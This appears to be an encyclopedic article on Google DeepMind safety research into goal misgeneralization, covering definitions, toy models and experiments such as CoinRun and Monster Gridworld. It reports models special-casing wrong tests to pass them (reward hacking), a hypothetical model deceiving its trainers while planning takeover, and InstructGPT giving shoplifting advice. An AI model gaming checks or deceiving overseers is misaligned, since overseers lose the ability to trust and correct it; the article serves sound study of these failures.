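# Google DeepMind safety research on learning dynamics and goal misgeneralization

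## The team, its questions and the basic terms

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) is a research group at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Alignment means getting such a system to act as its designers intend. Among other things, the team studies how training affects what a model will do in situations that the training never covered. Many of the early experiments used small simulated worlds or very small networks. By 2026 the team was studying Gemini, Google's family of large language models.

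### The team

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes ASAT as Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could not recover. According to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), the team focuses on more severe harms from more advanced systems than the rest of the company does.

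Rohin Shah leads the team. In a 2026 interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin introduced him as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda leads the group within ASAT that works on interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model. In early 2025, when Google DeepMind was recruiting for the team, Anca Dragan, Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led it, with the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. Dragan and Shah have since signed an essay together about keeping models' written reasoning readable. It was for the DeepMind Institute, the laboratory's outlet for essays on AGI.

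DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, and ASAT grew out of two later groups, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. In an earlier hiring notice, DeepMind described the Alignment group's problem as AI systems that knowingly act against their designers' wishes. Scalable Alignment worked on getting very capable agents to do what people want, even when people find it hard to know what that is. Research on wrongly learned goals fits best with the old Alignment group's problem, since a model can learn such a goal even when the people training it knew what they wanted and rewarded it correctly.

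The team has no department for this research. Shah wrote in the 2025 recruitment post that researchers mostly pick their own projects, as long as they can find enough collaborators and persuade him that the work has a decent chance of helping. He guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, but called the number completely made up. Shah and Farquhar's 2026 summary has no heading for learning dynamics either. They put one training method under oversight and the studies of Gemini's training under a newer area, Deep Alignment.

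What holds the projects together is more a habit of mind. Farquhar and Shah say that the team prefers producing evidence on disputed factual questions to advocacy, and would rather find the conditions under which a training practice is dangerous than build a demonstration that it can be. They also say that arguments about future AI drive much of the work. The typical target is a system of roughly human "raw intelligence" that speeds up research through other advantages such as speed, and they don't mean superintelligence. This is a recruiting post, and its comparison with the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI rests, as they acknowledge, on their own perception. But they also admit a cost: the focus on future systems has probably made the team late to useful work on present ones. (The team has since moved towards working on Gemini's own training.)

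The team's position inside the company also has practical benefits for this research. Farquhar and Shah list access to frontier models, large amounts of computing power, and information about how those models were developed. An outside researcher can usually query a finished commercial model but can't retrain it with one part of the training changed, which makes it hard to study what training does.

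### One set of data, many programs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little until the outputs score well on the training examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Training is in effect a search for a program that fits the examples, and the designers find out what kind of program they have by watching it run.

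Many programs can fit the same data. For example, the rule 2ⁿ produces the numbers 2, 4, 8 for n = 1, 2, 3, and gives 16 as the fourth term. The rule n² − n + 2 produces the same three numbers but gives 14 as the fourth. Adding a multiple of (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to either rule leaves the first three terms unchanged, because the product is zero for each of them, but can make the fourth term any number. A network that had learned any of these rules would get a perfect score if it were tested only on the first three terms.

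The same thing happens with behaviour. Suppose a company trains an assistant on conversations in which every claim users make happens to be true, so the correct response is always to agree. Although all the feedback is correct, it fits two programs, "agree with what is true" and "agree with the user". They differ only when a user says something false, which never happens in training.

The company should add some conversations with false claims to the training data, which would rule out "agree with the user". Other programs would still fit, such as "agree with the user unless the error is an obvious one", and no finite set of examples can rule them all out. Designers also can't easily include some situations in the training data, because they don't exist yet or would be dangerous to stage convincingly. For those cases, designers need to know something about which programs training tends to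 produce.

### How training works, and the terms for what comes out

A modern language model goes through several kinds of training. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Given "She put the kettle on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the right word. If the model gave "stove" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Training this way on an enormous body of text produces a model that can continue almost any document but is not yet an assistant. It may well respond to a question with a list of further questions, since many web pages look like that.

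The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the pretrained model to imitate example responses. An example might pair the request "Summarise this email in one line" with a good one-line summary. Developers calculate the penalty much as before and apply it to the words of the response. People write some of these responses, but another model, called the teacher, often supplies them. Researchers call one complete response or sequence of actions a rollout.

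In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying a correct answer. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. For a programming task, the reward might be 1 if the finished code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The model can therefore find solutions that nobody has shown it, but two quite different ways of getting a 1 also count as equally good.

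One might expect equal reward to leave two strategies on an equal footing, and in general it doesn't. Say that a model uses strategy A in 30% of its attempts, B in 10% and C in 60%, and that A and B always earn 1 while C always earns 0. The average reward is 0.4. In a simple form of reinforcement learning the model holds an internal score for each strategy, which sets how often it uses that strategy. Each score changes in proportion to the strategy's frequency times the gap between its reward and the average:

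- A rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18.
- B rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06.
- C falls by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

A gains three times as much as B for the same reward, so its lead grows. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) models such rich-get-richer effects mathematically and applies the idea to a model's reasoning. Reward normally depends on what a model does, and rarely on its internal workings or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If A and B are two lines of reasoning that lead to the same action, they earn the same reward, and one may become dominant only because it was more common at the start. How far this toy model applies to a full-size training run is a separate empirical question.

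Generalisation is what a model does with inputs that were not in its training data. In everyday use the word implies success, as when a spam filter correctly junks a new message. Researchers also use it neutrally, so a model can generalise in a way nobody wanted.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it is later used in. Suppose the spam filter was trained on a law firm's email, where the word "prescription" appeared only in advertisements for pills, and was then installed at a hospital. The filter may have learned to recognise either advertisements or the word itself, and both would have given the same results at the law firm. If it learned the word, it could send a lot of the hospital's ordinary email to the junk folder.

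Under distribution shift, a model sometimes stops working, as a speech recogniser might in a very noisy room. In goal misgeneralization, the model keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. This second failure is more worrying for anyone concerned with very capable systems, because the model's skill makes the outcome worse.

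Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour one solution over another when both fit the training data. Suppose five measurements lie close to a straight line. Many curves, some gentle and some wild, can pass through all five points exactly but differ everywhere else. A fitting procedure that penalises large coefficients will tend to choose a gentle one. Weight decay is a similar penalty for neural networks, which pushes the parameters towards zero during training. Inductive bias also comes from the network's design and from the point where training starts, as with strategies A and B above. Fine-tuning a language model starts from the pretrained model, so if no example response covers some kind of request, behaviour learned in pretraining may determine how the model responds.

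A small agent in a simulated world often starts from random parameters and gets one kind of training. Gemini goes through several kinds in turn, so researchers have to ask which stage produced a given behaviour before asking why.

### The main works, by date

- **2022.** In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind took up the problem of models that learn the wrong goal from correct feedback.
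- **2023.** *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* is about whether an agent with a goal learned in training would tend to avoid shutdown and keep its options open.
- **2023.** *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* concerns grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data perfectly.
- **2025.** Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method against reward hacking, which means getting high reward by a route the designers did not intend.
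- **2025.** *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is the team's overall plan, and Shah and Farquhar still recommended it in July 2026 as the best account of their vision.
- **2026.** For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers compared versions of Gemini that had only pretraining and SFT with the versions that Google released.
- **2026.** Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* deals with attempts to get rid of a trait by deleting the training responses that show it.
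- **2026.** Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* is about the opposite task, adding traits that the developers want.

The team itself did the work on MONA, the plan and the three Gemini studies. Nanda's interpretability group produced the Gemini studies and released them in June 2026 as informal research updates, which are more provisional than full papers.

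Outsiders have carried out a larger body of research around this core with the team's advice. Shah and Farquhar count over 70 such pieces in two years. In early 2025 Shah reported that about ten team members did substantial mentoring and had supervised some 50 external researchers over the previous year, who produced about 25 papers. Some of this mentoring runs through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, and the group studying Gemini's fine-tuning data pointed to forthcoming MATS work on the same filtering problem. Farquhar and Shah say they work this way because many of the team's ideas gain little from being pursued inside a frontier laboratory, so it can be better to pursue them elsewhere. Advised work has its own authors and often uses models that anyone can download, which makes it easier for others to check. But it is not fully independent confirmation,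 since the team may have suggested the question and helped to design the test.

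## How a model can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

The assistant that learned to agree with its users received only correct feedback, but its training data was still consistent with two different programs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a general model of this situation that applies to any system that learns from data, not only to neural networks.

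### Two functions with the same score

Each setting of the parameters θ picks out one function, f_θ, from a family of functions, and a scoring function s measures how well f_θ does on the training data. Training can select the wrong function when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, score equally well but lead to different behavior in the situations the system meets later.

Shah and colleagues describe a toy case in which an assistant books flights for a user called Alice. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. It learns the weights by searching for a set that reproduces Alice's past choices. Alice's real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight, but the assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2, which also fit those choices. The first two trips below are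 the training examples, and the third is an extra trip for which the two sets of weights lead to different bookings.

| Trip | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's total | Assistant's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Alice's choice) | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| 2 (Alice's choice) | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
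| 3 | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

On trips 1 and 2, both sets of weights put Alice's choice first. On trip 3, Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night one. Alice always took the only non-stop flight, so her choices barely constrain the weights for cost and night. If c, s and n are the weights for cost, stops and night, the training examples require only that 3c ≥ s, n ≥ c + s and c + n ≥ s. With s at −5, c and n can both be positive.

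Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their model shows only that a system could end up with either setting. It doesn't predict which, although inductive bias will usually make one much more likely.

A model can learn the wrong goal even if the two goals don't earn exactly the same reward in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider an agent trained mostly in situations where the true goal and a proxy goal call for the same behaviour. The goals call for different behaviour in only a small fraction α of situations. If total reward in each situation runs from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those situations, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the best possible average reward, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore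 produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal.

Suppose α is 1%, and 90% of the situations the agent meets after training distinguish the goals, with a loss of more than 0.5 in each. The average loss then rises from at most 0.01 to more than 0.45. So the training data can contain correct feedback against the wrong goal that is still too rare to matter. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose having an adversary repeatedly pick the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. This only helps if the reward is also correct in those unusual situations, which they assume.

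### What it means to have a goal

The flight assistant's goal is three numbers that anyone can read, so it is easy to tell that the goal is wrong. Because a neural network has no such list, Shah and colleagues define a model's goals and capabilities by what it does, or could easily be made to do.

They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the model already does the corresponding task well there, with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting,

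- the model has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

For the flight assistant, quick tuning could mean changing the three weights by hand. The assistant is capable of booking the flights Alice wants, since someone could type in her real weights, but not of finding the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because that would need a feature it doesn't have.

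The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal or to want anything. Shah and colleagues took this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had aims. A model therefore rarely has a single goal in this sense. For example, weights of 0.999, −5 and 2 describe the assistant's test bookings just as well as 1, −5 and 2. The definition also sets no thresholds for "quickly" and "well", and the group calls its account of capability provisional.

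### How it differs from specification gaming

An assistant could also book terrible flights because its designers rewarded the wrong thing, which would be specification gaming. To separate the two failures, Shah and colleagues use three objectives adapted from a 2018 DeepMind blog post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind. The *design objective* is what they use to build the system, in this case the scoring function. The *revealed objective* is whatever best describes what the system does.

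Suppose that a second team builds an assistant for Alice and rewards it for finding the lowest fare.

| | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Non-stop, by day, cheap | Non-stop, by day, cheap |
| Design objective | Lowest fare | Match the choices Alice made |
| Revealed objective | Lowest fare, with any number of stops | Expensive non-stop flights at night |
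| Where the gap is | Between ideal and design | Between design and revealed |

The second team's assistant does what its reward encouraged, and more training on the same reward would only make it better at finding cheap flights with three stops, so its designers have to change the reward. The original assistant received correct feedback but needed one more example, in which Alice picks a cheap daytime flight over an expensive night flight when both are non-stop. That example would have ruled out the weights it learned.

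Many researchers call the gap between ideal and design *outer misalignment*, and the gap between design and revealed *inner misalignment*.

### Two other definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "inner" and "outer", but with a narrower meaning. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is a *mesa-optimiser*. The inner alignment problem, in the paper's sense, is to close the gap between the network's internal objective and the one used to train it.

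They looked inside the system because, if only behaviour counts, even a bottle cap has an objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, and it achieves this perfectly. Shah and colleagues deal with the problem less formally, by requiring that the model in each of their paper's examples get a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. They treat mesa-optimisation as one type of goal misgeneralization and don't assume that a model needs internal search to pursue the wrong goal.

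Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed the term from Shah's group and defined it for reinforcement learning only. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes in a new environment. It may be an "agent" pursuing some reward function R, or a "device" following a fixed rule that serves no particular aim. The probability of the path under the agent explanation is

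p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where the sum runs over possible reward functions and η(R) is how plausible each one was beforehand. A similar sum over fixed rules gives p_dev(τ). If the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ), it has misgeneralised its goal.

This replaces a judgement with a calculation, but someone still has to choose the prior plausibilities. It also doesn't require that the model could have achieved the intended goal. Shah and colleagues added that requirement because they would class an agent's inability to do the job in new surroundings as a failure of capability.

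In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it goes to the red objects. Under Shah's definition, one would check whether a little tuning gets the agent to the blue doors. Langosco's group would ask whether "it pursues red things" explains the agent's path better than a fixed rule does. To call the agent a misaligned mesa-optimiser, one would have to look inside the network and find a search process aimed at red objects, which is much harder. I think examining behaviour is the more useful place to start when deciding whether a deployed system is safe, but it is less helpful for predicting what the agent will do in a third kind of maze.

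Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a stricter definition that allows a proof. Under this definition, an agent misgeneralises if it is optimal by the training objective in every training situation, but in new situations is optimal by some other objective and does very badly by the original one. They prove that if two such objectives can't be distinguished in the training situations, and the training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it might produce one that misgeneralises. Real training has inductive biases that favour some of these agents over others, so the proof doesn't show how often this happens.

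### A case where nobody knows what the reward was

All of these definitions depend on someone being able to tell whether the feedback was correct. That can be surprisingly hard when a language model is trained on human judgements.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and rank the model's outputs, then used the rankings to train a second model that supplied the reward. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the original GPT-3 continued with more questions of the same sort, while InstructGPT gave advice, including choosing a quiet part of the shop, switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

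Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They guess that the training data contained few harmful requests. On harmless ones, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same behaviour, so training could have produced either goal. The model's broad generalisation elsewhere gives this some support. Ouyang and colleagues found that it could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. They welcomed this as a sign that it had learned to follow instructions in general, but a model that had learned to do that might also follow an instruction to explain shoplifting.

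But OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. If the contractors ranked answers like this one highly, the model did what its feedback encouraged and the fault lay in the reward. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed, in a private exchange with Shah's group, that the rankings on such questions were probably noisy, with some contractors preferring the harmful answer and others not. The group concluded that the case was still unclear. The model would give the same answer under either explanation, so telling them apart would require data on how many harmful requests the contractors ranked and which answers they preferred.

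### Correct answers that taught a model to cheat

In a 2025 experiment, described in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the researchers knew what they had rewarded. Ariana Azarbal and a colleague, mentored by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. An honest solution would fail the wrong test, so to pass them all the model had to add a special case for it, which the researchers counted as a hack.

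They first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones and used another language model to filter out any remaining hacks. Azarbal also read many of the responses and removed two or three hacks that the filter missed. This left 146 examples, all with honest solutions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples in two ways, either keeping the instruction to pass the tests or replacing it with a more innocent prompt.

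Training made the model hack less when the instruction was left in, as expected, but significantly more on new problems of the same kind when the prompt was innocent. The reasoning that came before the honest code probably explains the increase. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. The model learned to produce this sort of reasoning without being told to, and the reasoning seems to have made hacking more likely.

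The researchers repeated the training on other OpenAI models, using the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot. But in every model, it ended up higher with the innocent prompt than with the original instruction. The effect is therefore probably not just a hidden signal that GPT-4o-mini passes to copies of itself.

It is debatable whether this is goal misgeneralization. Azarbal and her colleague distinguish their result from it, since their training and test problems came from the same source and the training data didn't leave out a kind of problem on which the goals would lead to different behavior. One commenter answered that filtering out the hacks was itself a distribution shift, because nobody filters the model's responses at test time. The word "perfect" is also debatable. The labels were perfect for the final code,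 but the model was also learning to imitate the reasoning, and nobody had checked that the reasoning was the kind they wanted. If the reasoning counts as part of the output, some of the training data was bad.

Turner thought the result supported the view that training strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded answer as well as the answer itself. Oliver Daniels objected that, since before 2022, research on goal misgeneralization had been about models getting high reward for the wrong reasons. The experiment can't separate these readings very well. Several commenters suggested training on the code with the reasoning removed to see how much of the effect comes from the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. They tested only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models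 hack. Azarbal has since worked on the reverse procedure, which generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and then trains on them under a more permissive one.

### Whether "inner" and "outer" are useful

Shah has come to doubt the value of sorting failures into inner and outer. In *Pop quiz*, he describes giving more than ten full-time alignment researchers a story about a model that writes pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Programmers merge the requests they judge useful, and each merge earns the model a reward. In training, their judgments are always correct. Once deployed, the model forces people to spend all day merging useless code. Most of the researchers called this an outer failure.

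He also gave them a version in which the model knew it was in training and wrote useful code to trick the programmers while it planned to take over. Almost everyone called that an inner failure. But this version only adds one fact to the shorter story, so if it is clearly an inner failure, the shorter story can't be clearly an outer one.

Shah attributes the difficulty of classifying the failure to uncertainty about the design objective. If the objective was "write code that programmers judge useful", the reward was right and the model learned something else, but if it was "get programmers to click merge", the reward was wrong from the start. The two objectives differ only in situations that never came up in training, so the classification depends on what the reward *would* have been there. In a simple video game, the answer is obvious because the reward is a piece of code. A commenter pointed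 out that designers can often find out by asking the people who gave the feedback. The commenter also objected that a reward the model never received can't have affected what it learned, so it is a strange basis for classifying the failure.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an agent that predicts its evaluators' verdicts instead of reporting what it believes, even if the evaluators are right throughout training. This can happen when the evaluators could make mistakes outside training and the training method has no preference among equally capable agents.

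One could instead classify failures only by the feedback the model actually received. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if it was good and the model still went wrong. This avoids hypothetical rewards but requires a definition of good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, both pull-request stories are inner failures. If the outputs must also be produced for good reasons, the story with the deceptive model becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded deception. How to classify the perfect-labels experiment depends on the same choice. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests asking whether wrong rewards or inductive biases were the main cause, but as Shah says, there is often no single main cause.

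Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* goes further and rejects the plan behind the terms, in which designers write down an objective that captures what they want and then get the model to care about exactly that objective. Turner thinks this makes the job harder than it needs to be. A model that cares about getting high marks for making diamonds has a reason to look for mistakes in the marking, unlike one that cares about diamonds. Turner compares the training objective to a chisel, which shapes a statue without having to look like one. If that is right, the learned goal doesn't have to match the reward, as long as it is the goal people wanted.

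The best defence of the distinction is that it helps designers decide what to fix. In the comments on *Pop quiz*, one reader proposed asking whether training ever rewarded the model for doing something its designers didn't want. If it did, they should fix the feedback. If it didn't, better feedback on the same situations won't help, and they need more varied situations or a different inductive bias. Shah accepted this as a workable definition but objected that most real failures will be a mixture, and that nobody can say how many bad rewards it takes for a failure to count as outer. The same reader thought the terms would stop being meaningful once training also gave feedback on a model's thoughts.

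Shah would use the labels only for clear cases and otherwise talk directly about the quality of the feedback, the range of the training data and what the model knows that its overseers don't. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still divides misalignment into goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization, and the team's 2025 safety plan uses much the same split. The standard examples of goal misgeneralization are simulated worlds in which the reward is a few lines of code and nobody has to guess what the designers would have rewarded.

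## Experiments that produced misgeneralised goals

An agent that does badly in a new situation may simply have stopped working. To rule that out, Shah and colleagues set three tests for their examples:

- *Misgeneralization*: the model behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, with no further training there.
- *Robust capabilities*: it visibly keeps its skills in the new setting.
- *Attributable goal*: there is some non-trivial task on which it scores close to the best possible in the new setting.

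When the researchers turned one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck in one spot and did nothing coherent. This behaviour passes the first test but fails the other two.

### CoinRun

The best-known example comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by touching a coin, which is worth 10. In training the coin always sat at the far right, against a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles competently.

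An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see, and their agent missed the coin a little less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run). Their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

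Both groups found that a little variety in the coin's position during training helped a lot. In Langosco's version, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The DeepMind researchers instead varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere. So the training levels only had to break the link between the coin and the end of the level, without covering the positions in the test.

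The original agent's behaviour fit both "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to distinguish between them. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, which supports "go right". But the agent's critic, a second component that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, with or without a coin. The two components had learned different wrong goals, so inferring the agent's goal from its critic would have led to a wrong prediction of its behaviour.

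Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved their performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake, probably because its internal state didn't represent the coin at all. This makes CoinRun a slightly less clean example of goal misgeneralization, which requires an agent that someone could easily get to pursue the intended goal. An agent that doesn't register coins may have a fair amount left to learn.

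### Monster Gridworld

In CoinRun, someone has to move the coin to expose the problem. In Monster Gridworld, the agent only has to run for longer.

The world is a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it picks up and nothing for a shield. It loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once they are gone.

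Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. The intended goal was to collect apples and avoid monsters. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in training. Later in the long episodes, the agents had often destroyed every monster, but they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The goal they had learned was roughly to collect apples and shields.

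The training data contained the information needed to tell these goals apart, because the agents got points for the apples they ate and never got any for shields. But an agent that ignored the difference lost few points in 25 steps. The agents also didn't fully adopt the wrong goal, since their preference for shields weakened somewhat once the monsters were gone. That makes it harder to say which task they were nearly optimal at.

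Longer training episodes fixed the problem. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced the world without monsters, and behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. For each episode length, the researchers trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each, so the result doesn't depend on one odd training run.

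### Tree Gridworld

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even if training never ends. An agent that keeps learning while it works should eventually receive correct feedback in every new situation, but in Tree Gridworld, a small simulated environment, that feedback comes too late.

The agent earns +1 for each tree it chops down on a 10 × 10 grid that starts with ten trees. Whenever there are fewer than ten, a new tree appears at each step with probability

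r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max)),

where n is the number of trees standing. In the main experiment r_min was one in a million, r_max was 0.3 and n_max was 10. With nine trees standing, r is about 0.29. With three it is 0.17, with one it is 0.09, and with none it drops to one in a million. In the long run the agent can't chop trees faster than they appear, so it should leave most of them standing.

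At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid was usually full of trees. Every improvement in chopping raised its reward, and its experience was equally consistent with the goals "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once the agent was good enough for the difference to matter, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world it was learning in, and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone. By the end it largely held back when six or fewer were standing, chopped readily at seven or more, and usually kept between six and nine on the grid.

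The recovery depended on that one-in-a-million chance. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the agent still destroyed the forest, which then could not grow back however much the agent learned.

This experiment has no separate test phase, so the researchers treat everything the agent has experienced so far as training data and whatever it does next as the test. On that reading, the agent's growing skill caused the distribution shift. One could object that the agent just hadn't learned how trees grow back, which seems more like ignorance than a wrong goal. The effect on the forest is the same either way, and the behavioural definition doesn't separate the two explanations very well.

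### "What's 6?"

Goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning, or even a change to a model's parameters. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample conversations about arithmetic. In each, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression with two unknown variables, such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each variable in turn, then gives the answer.

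The researchers tested Gopher on 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. It did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" After the user replied that 6 was 6, Gopher gave the answer, 8. The prompt had explained that the computer gives the value of the expression once it has the values of all the variables, so the intended goal was to compute the answer with as few questions as possible. Gopher behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

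This failure is trivial, but it is one of the clearer examples of goal misgeneralization because Gopher plainly could do the arithmetic. It got the sum right as soon as it had asked its unnecessary question. The obvious remedy is to add a conversation with no unknown values to the prompt.

### Following a bad guide

The researchers designed the gridworlds and the arithmetic prompt to produce misgeneralised goals. They found their last clear example in an agent that other DeepMind researchers had built for a different purpose.

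In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) set out to train an agent that could learn by watching others. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D landscape in a hidden order that changed each episode. It received +1 for visiting the correct next sphere and −1 for a wrong one. The order was a loop that could be followed in either direction, so with n spheres a random guess at the order was right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or one in twelve for five spheres. During training, a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order was often present, then disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route after it had gone. It was not directly rewarded for following, although part of its training taught it to predict the bot's position.

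Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. The agent had learned to imitate the demonstrator rather than to pursue the intended goal of visiting the spheres that earned points.

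Bhoopchand and colleagues also found that their agent reproduced a wrong route even after the bot that had shown it was gone. In an earlier version of their work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the agent also kept following a bot that started correctly and went wrong halfway through. The group called the failure unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. They suggested, as an untested hypothesis, that adding noisy experts and experts with different aims to training would teach the agent whom to copy.

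This agent may not have been able to do what the designers wanted, which was to notice the penalties, leave the bot and work out the order by trial and error. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that it couldn't solve the task without a bot. In a simpler world with four spheres and no obstacles, continued training did produce an agent that tried out orders for itself and no longer needed help. The main agent's training made the worlds harder whenever the agent became good at following and remembering, which probably kept it dependent on the bot. Even if it couldn't work out the order, it could have done much better by standing still.

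### Attempts that didn't work

Shah and colleagues admit that they deliberately designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how often training produces a wrong goal. InstructGPT, which they cite as an example from outside the lab, may not be a case of goal misgeneralization. They also point to image classifiers that went wrong without anyone intending it. One was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, and another judged chest X-rays partly by which hospital they came from. These cases don't show how common the problem is either, because nobody has counted how often training works as intended.

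On the video page that accompanies their work, Shah and colleagues also marked the CoinRun and Monster Gridworld clips as cherry-picked and put randomly chosen ones beside them.

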